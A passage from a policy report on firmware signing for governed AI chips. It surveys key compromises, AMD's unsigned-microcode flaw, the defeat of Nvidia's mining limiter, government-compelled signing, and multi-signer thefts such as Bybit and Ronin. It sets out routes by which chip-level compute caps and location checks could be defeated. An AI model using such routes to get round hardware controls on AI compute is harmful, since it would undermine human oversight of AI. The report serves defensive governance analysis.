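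Mozilla marked the key as compromised, not retired. Xakep explains that this puts every earlier signature made with the key in doubt, so manual signature checks on old versions of Firefox may fail. It seems to be Mozilla's first such revocation since at least 2015, after five keys that expired. A chipmaker that revoked a working key would face the same problem. It would have to re-sign all its current firmware with a new key, and any owner who had not yet updated would be running firmware of doubtful origin.

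In October 2026, Keystone, which makes small devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, took the more drastic step of deciding to destroy 18,835 of them. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) reports that a breach of the company's website had exposed 25,964 buyers' records and the key that proves a device is genuine. With that key, a counterfeiter could make devices that pass the check. Protos' *Keystone to destroy almost 19,000 wallets after device key leak* adds that the devices to be destroyed are finished ones not yet shipped, and that newly built devices will have a new key. The first sign of the breach was a customer's report of a scam call that used details of an order.

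Keystone's key does not sign firmware, but a similar key matters for governed chips. Someone who stole the key behind a chipmaker's identity credentials could create a second set of credentials for any smuggled chip and defeat a location check without opening the chip. Destroying unsold stock would not help with chips already in use.

### Certificates in the wrong hands

Certificate authorities vouch for the keys that sign Windows programs. DigiCert, one of the largest, issued the two ASUS certificates that ShadowHammer misused. In 2026 an intruder got into the computers of two DigiCert support staff and found codes for certificates that customers had ordered but not yet collected. Each code was enough to collect a genuine code-signing certificate in that customer's name, as Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) explains.

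These were certificates of the stricter type that had apparently been out of reach for the ASUS intruders. The intruder obtained new certificates, so nobody had to steal a key from a hardware device, and criminals used the certificates to sign malware. DigiCert contained the first computer within a day but missed the second for almost two weeks because its security software was not working properly. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, 27 of which it tied to the intruder. Members of the public had reported 11 of the 27 after seeing them on malware. DigiCert, which called itself lucky, found the second computer with the help of one persistent researcher.

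Certificate authorities had more security failures in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates* warns that anyone with the leaked keys could impersonate any website, and that billions of older devices and programs might remain vulnerable even after the fixes. In *Your MCU Likely Escaped the eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, Mangum (2026) discusses a compromise at the certificate authority eMudhra that became public on 20 October. He thinks it probably did not affect the small processors inside simple connected devices.

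A GPU does not rely on certificate authorities to check its firmware, so neither incident could have produced firmware that a GPU would accept. A chipmaker could still suffer an attack like the one on DigiCert. An intruder who added an extra working key to those awaiting certification would get a valid certificate for it without access to the root key.

### Devices that accepted what they should have rejected

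Keeping a signing key secret does not protect a device whose signature check is faulty. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD, which makes processors for PCs and servers, that many of its chips would accept microcode that AMD had never signed. Microcode is a layer of instructions inside a processor that determines how it carries out each operation. The processors did check signatures, but the function they used to make fingerprints of keys and updates was not a secure hash, so the researchers could produce their own updates that passed the check.

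A harmless demonstration, published with the finding in early 2025, made the processor's random number generator always return 4. The flaw affected chips going back to 2017. An attacker needed administrator rights on the machine, and altered microcode lasted only until the processor lost power. Those conditions reduce the risk for a company that runs its own servers. They protect a government much less, because the owner of a governed chip is its administrator and can reload the altered code after every restart.

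AMD fixed the flaw with a signed update, but an owner who wanted to keep the flaw could decline to install it. The update also let customers who rent protected virtual machines check by attestation whether a server had the fix. A government could use attestation the same way, but only for chips that owners were required to connect.

*AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram, 2026) describes an attack on a Windows backup program that fetched a settings file from its maker without verifying who had written it. Somebody altered the file so that the program's promotional messages led to a tool for controlling the computer remotely. The researchers saw the altered file only in short bursts, on 28 May and 16 July 2026, and the genuine one returned straight afterwards. Signing the main program did not protect the settings file, which could change how the program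 behaved. If a compute cap were in a separate settings file, the chip would have to check that file as strictly as its firmware.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to enforce a rule on GPUs against their owners' wishes. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not find any. In February, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and slowed it by about half. A company spokesman said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

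Nvidia accidentally disabled the RTX 3060's cryptocurrency-mining limiter within about three weeks of the card's launch. A test driver it published for developers contained internal code that switched the limiter off in some configurations. Owners and hardware reviewers noticed within days. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies remained online and the company could not recall them. Later RTX 3060 cards came with a revised limiter that needed a newer driver.

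Every check accepted the driver because it came from Nvidia, and one mistaken release, without any outside attack, undid a rule that depended on three components together. For a compute cap, a comparable mistake would be to publish an internal test build of the firmware. Rollback protection would not remove that build from chips whose owners declined later versions.

In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. Threatening to publish the company's secrets, it demanded an update to remove the mining limiter from all of Nvidia's current-generation cards, and later demanded that Nvidia also make its drivers open source. Nvidia did not give in. The group had tried to use Nvidia's signing authority without taking its key. Governments can apply pressure in other ways, which raise their own legal questions.

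The group's leaks included two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software. They had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with old certificates so that old hardware would keep working. Within days, researchers found malware signed with them. The leaked certificates could not sign GPU firmware, and there is no public evidence that the intruders got a key that could.

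Miners eventually got around the limiter without a signature. In May 2022 NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. The limiter had lasted about 15 months against people with a financial reason to beat it. Governed chips could have stronger protection than a consumer graphics card, but their rules would also attract richer opponents.

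### What would have helped

The table assumes that the device itself enforced each remedy and that the extra signers used their own equipment. "Limit on updates" means any design that restricts what a valid signature can do.

| Case | What failed | Time to discovery | Who found it | Several signers? | Public log? | Limit on updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowHammer, 2018 | Control of signing and update servers | 7 to 8 months | Kaspersky | Yes, if they compared files with ASUS's releases | Yes | Little |
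| SolarWinds, 2020 | Code altered before signing | Almost 9 months | FireEye, a victim | Only if they compiled the program themselves | Little | Little |
| Nvidia driver, 2021 | Test code in an official release | Days | Owners and reviewers | Yes, if they tested it | Little | Yes, if the rule was in fixed hardware |
| Nvidia certificates, 2022 | Custody of old keys | Days | Security researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes, by refusing expired certificates |
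| MSI, 2023 | Custody of firmware keys | About a month after MSI announced the breach | Binarly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| PKfail, 2024 | Test keys left in products | 12 years | Binarly | Yes, if their keys were genuine | Partly | Partly |
| AMD microcode, 2025 | The chip's signature check | About 7 years | Google researchers | No | No | Only in fixed hardware |
| DigiCert, 2026 | Delivery of certificates | Up to 2 weeks | DigiCert and outsiders | Yes | Yes | Little |
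| DAEMON Tools, 2026 | Code altered before or during signing | Nearly a month | Kaspersky | Only if they compiled the program themselves | Little | Little |
| Mozilla, 2026 | Custody of a key | Not disclosed | Mozilla | Yes | Yes | Little |

Requiring several signers and keeping a public log help most when someone outside the vendor's normal process gets hold of a key or a signing system. They help little against altered code that goes through the normal process. Limiting what an update can do helps little in the PC cases because ordinary programs need broad permissions. ShadowHammer, for example, fetched and ran more code, which update tools do all the time. A compute cap is narrower, and code that updates can't change could stop any update from moving the cap outside a set range, no matter who signed it.

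The AMD flaw defeats nearly everything in the table, because a chip that cannot reliably verify signatures would accept forged approvals from every party.

Outsiders found the problem in most of these cases, often because they already had software on the victims' computers. Kaspersky caught ShadowHammer with a security scanner that its customers had installed. No comparable company monitors the firmware on data centre GPUs.

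### What known cases cannot show about frequency

These incidents show that vendors, including large ones with security teams, lose control of what they sign. We can't estimate how often this happens without knowing how many vendors sign software, for how long, and how many failures nobody has noticed. In the ShadowHammer investigation, Kaspersky found at least four companies compromised in similar ways, suspected three more, and wrote that the number of others was unknown. The four attacks that Techzine counts for 2026 are only the ones that Kaspersky investigated.

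Some kinds of failure are also more likely to be discovered than others. Malware on Windows PCs harms people who complain, and security companies earn money by finding it. Firmware signed as a favour to one chip owner harms nobody who would notice it. PKfail took 12 years to come to light and the AMD flaw about seven, so a clean record for chips sold since 2020 would mean little yet.

No misuse of an AI processor's firmware signing key has become public. Suppose, for illustration, that three vendors have each signed such firmware for 20 years, for a total of 60 vendor-years without a known incident. If each vendor had a 2% chance of losing control of its key in any year, the chance of a clean record would be $0.98^{60}$, or about 30%, so the record is quite compatible with that rate. Each vendor would then have about an 18% chance of losing control within ten years. If only half of all incidents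 became public, a 4% annual chance would fit the record equally well, and the ten-year risk would be about 34%.

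## Whether a government can compel a vendor to sign

A government has more leverage over a vendor than the criminals who tried to extort firmware changes from Nvidia, who could threaten only to publish stolen files. A government can fine a company, hold it in contempt of court or refuse it an export licence. If that pressure can make a vendor sign firmware it would otherwise refuse, the government in effect shares the vendor's signing authority, however well the vendor guards its key. The fullest public dispute over an order of this kind was Apple's 2016 fight with the FBI over a locked iPhone.

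### The order to Apple

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5C that the county, Farook's employer, had issued to him. It had a warrant and the county's consent to search the phone, but did not know the passcode. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the phone's security software would erase its data after ten failed tries.

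On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California granted the Justice Department's request for an order against Apple. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to disable the erase function, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, and remove any delay that the software added between guesses. Apple's hardware needed about 80 milliseconds per guess, so without the other protections the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under 14 minutes, or a million six-digit ones in about 22 hours.

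The order suggested that Apple supply a "signed iPhone Software file". The file would run in the phone's temporary memory, leave the stored data unchanged and contain the phone's unique identifier, so it would work only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises while the FBI guessed passcodes remotely. Apple could also propose another method, and it had five business days to object.

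The legal basis was the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". Here the order was meant to help carry out the search warrant. The government relied on a 1977 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. New York Telephone*, which required a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. Under that decision, a court considers how closely the company is connected to the matter, how heavily the order would burden it, and whether its help is necessary.

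Apple's signature largely settled whether the FBI needed Apple's help. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) that Apple had made its help necessary by designing the iPhone to run only software Apple had signed. Bryan Ford, in a Freedom to Tinker post, thought the FBI could probably write the altered software itself, but the department said the FBI would need Apple's source code as well as its signature.

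The two sides disagreed most about the burden. Apple estimated that the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The department called this modest for a company with 100,000 employees and offered to pay. It also cited a 1980 appeals court decision, *Mountain Bell*, that required a telephone company to program its computers to trace calls.

Apple (2016) replied that the software would create a lasting risk. The company makes one operating system for each model and adds a device-specific signature at installation, so once the special version existed, an engineer could adapt it to another phone of the same model in minutes. The department answered that an adapted copy would need a new signature, which Apple controlled. That is a good answer to fears of theft, but another court could order Apple to sign the copy, and FBI director James Comey had told Congress that he would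 "of course" go back to the courts in later cases.

In a footnote to its filing, the department went further. It said the government had refrained from asking for Apple's source code and signing key because it thought Apple would find that "less palatable", but that Apple could hand them over if it preferred, which might take less work. The footnote cited the case over Lavabit's encryption keys. Two pages later, the filing called Apple's source code and signature "the keys to the kingdom".

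### Whether a signature is speech

Apple asked Pym to cancel the order, claiming that it violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fifth, which guarantees due process (Fortune, 2016). Courts had already held that computer code can be speech. Apple argued that the government would be forcing the company to write code that contradicted Apple's public position on privacy and then sign that code, "thereby endorsing code that it deems dangerous".

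Freedom to Tinker's *Apple/FBI*, by the Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel, treats writing the code and signing it as separate questions. Appel had signed a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that compared the court order against Apple to the government dictating a letter and making Apple sign it. In his view, the government could not make Apple write the program, and even if the FBI wrote it, the government could not make Apple sign it. The signing argument matters more for AI chips, because a government could easily write a small change to a chip's rules itself.

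The Justice Department replied that courts routinely make people say things they would rather not, as when a witness has to testify. It said the order compelled conduct, namely removing barriers from one phone, and affected speech only incidentally. It added that Apple could write the code however it liked and that nobody outside the company would see it.

John Millington, a reader who commented on Appel's post, raised a better objection to the signing argument. He wrote that the signature would only "trick a machine", because everyone knew about the order and nobody would mistake the signature for Apple's opinion. He thought the case would be more interesting if Apple had to certify something false that people relied on. Appel also quotes Neil Richards, a law professor who doubted the general claim that code is speech but thought that authenticating a false security update could be "compelled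 false communication in a relationship of trust". Richards called the law on this point underdeveloped.

Millington's objection to the free-speech argument would be strong if the vendor received a public order, because the chip checks the signature mechanically and the chip's owner would know why the vendor had signed. The free-speech argument would be strongest if the order were secret and the vendor also had to list the altered firmware as genuine for attestation, because the vendor would then be misleading the auditors who rely on the list. The secrecy would also make it hardest for the vendor to argue its case in public.

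### How the case ended

The day before a hearing Pym had scheduled for 22 March 2016, the government asked her to postpone it because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. The method worked, and on 29 March Pym (2016), in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, cancelled her order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot. She never ruled on whether the All Writs Act allowed the order or whether a forced signature was forced speech.

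The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that one FBI unit had known of a contractor who was close to a way of unlocking the iPhone while the department was telling the court it needed Apple's help. The report did not find that officials had lied, but it supports Apple's complaint that the government had not exhausted its alternatives.

A New York judge did rule on a similar request. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist* describes a drug case in which the government wanted Apple to get past a suspect's lock screen. Apple had complied with earlier orders of this type, but this time Judge James Orenstein asked for its views before ruling, and Apple objected. He refused the request on 29 February 2016. His decision does not bind other courts, and the request did not require new software, because the phone ran an older system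 from which Apple could already extract data. In April, two senators published a draft bill that would have made companies give courts readable data, but they never introduced it.

### The same order for a chip

The All Writs Act would probably be a poor basis for compelling a vendor to sign firmware that changes a governed chip's compute cap. An order under the Act has to aid an existing proceeding. A warrant to search a company's computers might support an order to sign firmware that records the jobs run on them. If the government wanted to slow a foreign rival's chips or lift a favoured laboratory's cap, there would be no warrant for the order to aid, so it would need another law.

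Where the Act did apply, a chipmaker would have weaker defences than Apple had. Lifting a compute cap might take a few changed instructions, compared with the 12 to 40 person-weeks of work in Apple's case. The Supreme Court also noted in *New York Telephone* that the company used the same recording devices in its own business, so it had little reason to find them offensive. Apple could say that it had never built anything like the software the FBI wanted, but a vendor that signed new rules for a regulator every quarter could not make that argument.

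The American government may not need a court to compel Nvidia to sign firmware. It decides which AI chips the company can export, and it could approve sales on condition that the company signs particular firmware. Similarly, in the 1990s Microsoft signed encryption modules for use abroad only after confirming export approval. A company that agrees to such a condition has technically consented and may have no order to contest.

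### Lavabit's keys

Lavabit was a small American email provider with more than 400,000 users. In June 2013, the FBI got an order to collect data about one customer's messages, such as sender, recipient and time, but not their contents. *In re Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), an appeals court opinion, explains that Lavabit encrypted its connections with five pairs of keys shared by all its customers. The FBI could install its recording device, but it could not pick out the target's data without the private keys, which would also unlock every other customer's traffic.

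Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and hand it over at the end of the 60-day order, or daily for another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not check what he supplied. A judge ordered him to surrender the keys by 2 August. Levison produced an 11-page printout in four-point type that was largely illegible. The judge then imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison handed over usable keys and closed the company.

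The court of appeals upheld the penalty in April 2014. Levison had not argued in the lower court that the surveillance law did not cover encryption keys, so the judges held that he could no longer do so. Just Security notes that the court therefore never decided whether the law required him to disclose the keys. It did not consider his constitutional arguments either.

Lavabit's keys protected communications and did not sign software, though according to the opinion, anyone who had them could also impersonate the company's server. The case is relevant to chips because a court demanded a secret that protected all of Lavabit's customers in order to reach one of them, and a firmware signing key likewise protects all of a chip vendor's customers.

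Levison could escape by shutting down, though this ended his business and cut off his customers' email. A chipmaker that shut down would do far more damage if its chips needed regular licences or firmware renewals.

The court had sealed the proceedings, so when he closed the service he could tell his customers only that he refused to "become complicit in crimes against the American people". They learned the reason later.

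### The United Kingdom

British law has had a standing power of this kind since the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets the Home Secretary give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. The notice requires the operator to maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants, and a senior judge acting as a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. It can require the operator to remove encryption that the operator itself applied, and it can apply to companies abroad. The operator can ask for a review, but since 2024 it may not change its systems during the review in ways that would frustrate the notice.

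The Act does not mention signing keys, but complying with a notice can require a signed update. The best-known notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an Apple feature that encrypts iCloud backups with keys that only the user's devices hold. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to such backups for users anywhere in the world. Apple did not have the keys, so it would presumably have had to release software that obtained them. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that Apple refused and disabled the feature in Britain.

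Apple also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to keep the existence of the case secret. In April 2025 the tribunal refused and confirmed that Apple was challenging the Home Secretary's powers, but it did not confirm press reports of what the notice required. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users' backups.

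It is doubtful that a notice could cover Nvidia's firmware. The definition of a telecommunications operator is very broad and probably includes a company that rents out GPUs over the internet, but a company that only makes the chips fits it less well. A notice is also meant to help the authorities obtain communications and other information. Firmware that recorded a customer's jobs might serve that purpose, but firmware that raised or lowered a compute cap would not, because it collects no information.

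A recipient may not disclose a notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission. If Nvidia received one, it could not lawfully tell the owners of the chips without that permission.

### Australia

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 reaches further into the supply chain, covering companies that make or supply communications equipment and its components, and companies that develop or update software used with online services in Australia. This seems to include firmware on GPUs that run such services. Agencies can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to use an ability it already has, or, with the approval of the Attorney-General and the communications minister, order it to build a new one. The help must relate to serious crime or national security, and agencies still need any warrant they would have needed without the Act.

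The Act lists installing software as a kind of help, so it would probably cover an order to sign a special firmware version. Since a vendor can already sign firmware, an agency might not need the power to order a new capability. Australian ministers have pointed to the Act's main safeguard, which forbids any notice that would make a company create a "systemic weakness". The Act defines that as a weakness affecting a whole class of technology, but excludes one introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person.

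Suppose an agency wanted firmware that sent it a record of one company's jobs. The firmware would plainly be systemic if it did this on every chip of the model, but probably not if it checked the chip's identity first and acted only on that company's chips. The targeted version would have the same form as the firmware with lists of favoured and restricted chips, and as the ShadowHammer program with its list of targets. A further clause gives other customers some protection by barring anything likely to endanger the security of their information, but it would not help if the special code did nothing on their chips.

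The Act bars any notice that would prevent a company from repairing a systemic weakness, so the government could not order a vendor to leave a security hole open in every chip of a given model.

An employee or company that reveals a notice without permission commits an offence punishable by up to five years in prison. Companies may publish the number of notices they have received over a period of at least six months, and can ask for permission to say more. The government also reports yearly totals for police agencies. In the first few years, those reports listed dozens of voluntary requests and no orders to build a new capability. They exclude the domestic intelligence agency's use of the same powers.

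### Update channels that carried surveillance

In July 2009, BlackBerry owners in the United Arab Emirates received a message from their network operator, Etisalat, recommending an update to improve performance. The update drained their batteries, which led some of them to investigate. Research In Motion, the Canadian company that made the BlackBerry, said that it had not authorised the update or had any part in developing or distributing it, and that the software appeared to be a surveillance application. It also released a tool to remove the software. Etisalat maintained that the update dealt with a problem in switching between networks. The Emirati state owned most of Etisalat, but nobody has confirmed that the government ordered the update.

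Police have confirmed a more successful operation against EncroChat, a company that sold modified Android phones for encrypted messaging. A large share of its customers were criminals. French police found its servers in Roubaix, and in April 2020, working with Dutch police, they began sending an implant to the phones. The English Court of Appeal, ruling in 2021 on whether prosecutors could use the messages, recorded that the implant went to devices worldwide disguised as an update. It copied stored messages and then collected new ones until June, when the company discovered the intrusion and told customers to throw their phones away. Europol, the EU's police agency, later counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests.

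Police installed an implant on EncroChat phones without the company's cooperation and without having to compel it to sign anything. The French authorities have kept the technical details secret on national defence grounds, so the public doesn't know whether police used the company's signing key, got its servers to approve the implant, or found that the phones did not check signatures properly. Any of these would be possible against a chipmaker whose signing system was in a country with determined police.

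Governments may also be able to forge a vendor's signature without access to its systems. In June 2012 Microsoft confirmed that Flame, spying malware found mainly in the Middle East, carried certificates that made it look like Microsoft software. Its makers had forged one by exploiting an outdated hash function and used it to pass Flame off as a Windows update on local networks. Researchers suspected a state because of the skill involved, but no government has admitted responsibility.

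No vendor knowingly signed a surveillance tool in any of these cases. That fits the view that compelled signing is rare, perhaps because going around the vendor is quicker than fighting it in court. But all three cases came to light because the spying went wrong or because prosecutors needed the evidence. A vendor's quiet compliance would be much harder to notice than spyware that drains a phone's battery.

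### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful GPU designed for China to comply with American export controls. According to CPO Magazine, the regulator claimed that security experts in the United States had revealed that the chip could be tracked and disabled remotely. It demanded that Nvidia explain and supply documents.

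The regulator did not name the experts or publish any evidence, but it had obvious grounds for suspicion. The Chip Security Act, then before Congress, could give Nvidia's chips the tracking that China objected to. The US government had also stopped H20 sales in April and allowed them again in July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. Chinese buyers had reason to think that their supply depended on American politics, whether or not the chip contained anything unusual.

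In the blog post that also dismissed Clipper, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and a spokesperson repeated the denial. A signed file that disables an H20, or a chip that researchers have seen transmitting its location, could be evidence against the denial, but neither has appeared. Nvidia still cannot prove that it would never sign such a file, because that depends partly on what the US government might order.

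Chinese companies bought very few H20s afterwards. Press reports in August 2025 said officials were discouraging purchases, especially for government work. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said large orders had not come because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told China's biggest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for their market.

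President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow exports of the more powerful H200. TRT World reported at the time that analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it, and that the regulator had asked whether Nvidia's new location software could serve as a backdoor. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China.

China wants its companies to buy from domestic makers such as Huawei, and a security scare is a convenient reason, so these decisions are weak evidence about the chip's security. Buyers elsewhere face the same problem with Huawei, because a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Foreign customers of either country's vendors have to trust the vendor's government as well as the vendor.

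### What the lack of known orders means

No court, company or government has publicly confirmed an order that made a vendor sign altered firmware for an AI chip. There are few known demands on phone and cloud companies. Apple fought the American one in court and withdrew a feature to avoid complying with the British one. A large vendor has strong commercial reasons to resist, because foreign customers will leave if they suspect it of signing for its government. The poor sales of Nvidia's H20 give some idea of how much business a vendor could lose, even if suspicion was only one cause.

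The law would keep many such orders secret. Companies that receive a notice in Britain or Australia must not disclose it, and the public learned of the notice to Apple through a leak. The United States also has secret procedures. In 2008 Yahoo challenged a surveillance demand in a secret court and lost, and the public did not learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013. Court papers released in 2014 showed that the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The case concerned customers' messages rather than firmware, but it shows that a big company can fight a government and lose without its customers finding out for five years.

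The lack of reports that a government has compelled a vendor to sign firmware is stronger evidence against some kinds of order than others. If a government had made Nvidia slow a foreign rival's chips, the rival would have noticed within days and had every reason to complain, so the lack of complaints is fairly good evidence that this has not happened. An order to record one customer's jobs might go unnoticed for years, since few people outside the company examine GPU firmware. Unless governed chips refused any firmware that outside witnesses had not seen, the lack of reports would be almost no evidence against an order to lift a chip's limit for a domestic laboratory, which would gladly keep quiet.

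## Whether several signers stop what one would let through

A court order, a bribe or a break-in at one vendor would achieve much less if chips also required signatures from other parties. No AI chip on the market has a governance rule that several independent parties must sign, so the evidence on multi-party signing comes from other fields. The best-documented failures are two cryptocurrency thefts, and the best-documented success is the root key of the internet's domain name system. Large thefts become public, but nobody records when a second signer deters a thief, so the thefts are better evidence of how multi-party signing fails than of how often it does.

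### The Bybit theft

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, kept a large amount of the cryptocurrency ether in a wallet that paid out only when several keyholders signed. At least three had to sign, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The wallet was a small program on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. The keyholders reviewed each transaction on a web page from an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}, and signed it with hardware devices that held their keys.

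On 21 February 2025 Bybit's staff began a scheduled transfer from this offline wallet to one for daily business. Co-founder Ben Zhou wrote that every signer had seen the correct address, on a page with Safe's own URL, according to Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025). The transaction they signed replaced the wallet's program and gave attackers control of the wallet. Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korean hackers that the bureau calls TraderTraitor.

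The attackers had broken into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and changed the code behind the web page. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* cites a forensic report by the security company Sygnia, which found that the altered code specifically targeted Bybit's signers. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped trace the money, said the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on their hardware devices. The article also reports that investigators had recovered or frozen about $40 million, less than 3% of the total.

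Every signature was genuine and the wallet counted them correctly, so the attackers did not need to steal a key. Requiring ten signers would have made no difference if all ten had relied on the same page. By signing, the signers also replaced the program that counted signatures, so the attackers could then take the money without anyone's approval.

Officials who approve firmware for governed chips would probably rely on a summary on the vendor's website, because a person can't tell from a hash what the firmware does. Anyone who could alter that summary could get all the officials' signatures at once.

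### The Ronin bridge

The Ronin bridge moved cryptocurrency in and out of the online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators, the machines that held the keys. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them.

Ronin's *Back to Building* explains how the attackers got the fifth signature. In November 2021 Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game, for help with heavy traffic. Axie DAO ran another validator and let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022 attackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and obtained all five signatures from there. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million tokens worth a dollar each. According to UPI (2022), the FBI put the loss at $620 million and again blamed North Korean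 hackers.

The hypothetical odds given earlier for the 3-of-5 rule, with a 5% chance each year that any one keyholder is compromised, show how much it mattered who owned the keys.

| Who controls the nine keys | Chance that an attacker gets five |
|---|---|
| Nine separate parties | 0.003% |
| One company with four keys, five others with one each | 1.1% |
| One company able to use five keys | 5% |

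Ronin had published a 5-of-9 rule, but because of the forgotten permission it had the security of a single signer.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the company chose a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the others. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, so any two validators that fell behind could stop withdrawals. If each validator were independently unavailable 10% of the time, a 5-of-9 rule would fail about 0.09% of the time and an 8-of-9 rule about 23%. Ronin blamed the theft on its small number of validators and planned to increase them to 21, and eventually to more than 100, which would help only if different organisations ran them.

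The stolen money left in two transactions on a public ledger, but Sky Mavis did not notice for six days, until a user failed to withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals.

### The root key for domain names

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010 a chain of digital signatures, starting with a single root key, has protected its answers from forgery. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the system, keeps this key in hardware security modules in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Staff normally use it four times a year, in formal ceremonies.

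IANA is the part of ICANN that manages the root zone, the top level of the domain name system. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to insert their smartcards before a module holding the key will work. The officers come from several countries. They must belong to separate organisations and cannot be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. A separate key protects the backups. Seven outsiders each hold a share of that key, and any five of them can rebuild it.

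The policy also allows the key to sign only the short set of keys at the top of the system, and no signature may be valid for more than 21 days. IANA broadcasts the ceremonies and publishes the audit footage. The agenda for the 62nd ceremony, on 12 August 2026, was to sign for the last quarter of the year and destroy two old modules, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026).

No misuse of the root key has become public in 16 years. Problems with equipment and travel caused the known delays, and no officer is publicly known to have refused to take part because of what the key was about to sign. IANA postponed the ceremony of 12 February 2020 because a security mechanism on a safe had failed (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). A locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled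 for 0000 UTC*, reported that the safe was open and that the ceremony would start that night, about four days late.

The pandemic was a more serious test because officers could not travel and existing signatures would run out in the summer. Murphy (2020) reported in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* that ICANN's board had warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could meet. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), four officers sent staff the keys to their safe-deposit boxes, and staff stood in for them at the April ceremony. The staff planned to produce nine months of signatures instead of three so that the next ceremony could wait.

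For that ceremony, ICANN's staff had four officers' credentials, and three were enough. The officers were supposed to be a check on ICANN, but for a time that check depended on ICANN's honesty. Ronin's emergency permission was similar, but ICANN announced its arrangement in advance, and face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022, according to a timeline from NOG.fi.

The officers are also a weak defence against the American government, because both sites are in the United States. Under the policy, each site must store everything needed to activate its modules, and the officers keep only the keys to boxes there. The smartcards' PIN is in the published policy. The drilled safe shows that somebody who controlled the building for a few days could do without an officer's key. The system makes secret misuse by ICANN's own staff very difficult, but the officers could not physically stop the government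 from seizing what it needed.

Sharing a supplier also caused trouble. According to the NOG.fi timeline, ICANN created a replacement root key in 2023 but abandoned it because its hardware modules had reached the end of their life. It made another in 2024, which the root zone began using on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that the change went to plan, though ICANN had received reports of an impact on some systems and was still assessing whether the change was responsible. Since 2024 ICANN's policy has allowed for modules from two makers at once.

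### When one event captures every signer

The earlier odds gave an attacker a 0.12% chance each year of defeating a 3-of-5 rule, assuming independent signers. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of one event that captures all five, such as a break-in at a build system they share, an order from a court with power over them all, or a deceptive display like the one at Bybit. The total becomes

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.00116 \approx 1.1\%$$

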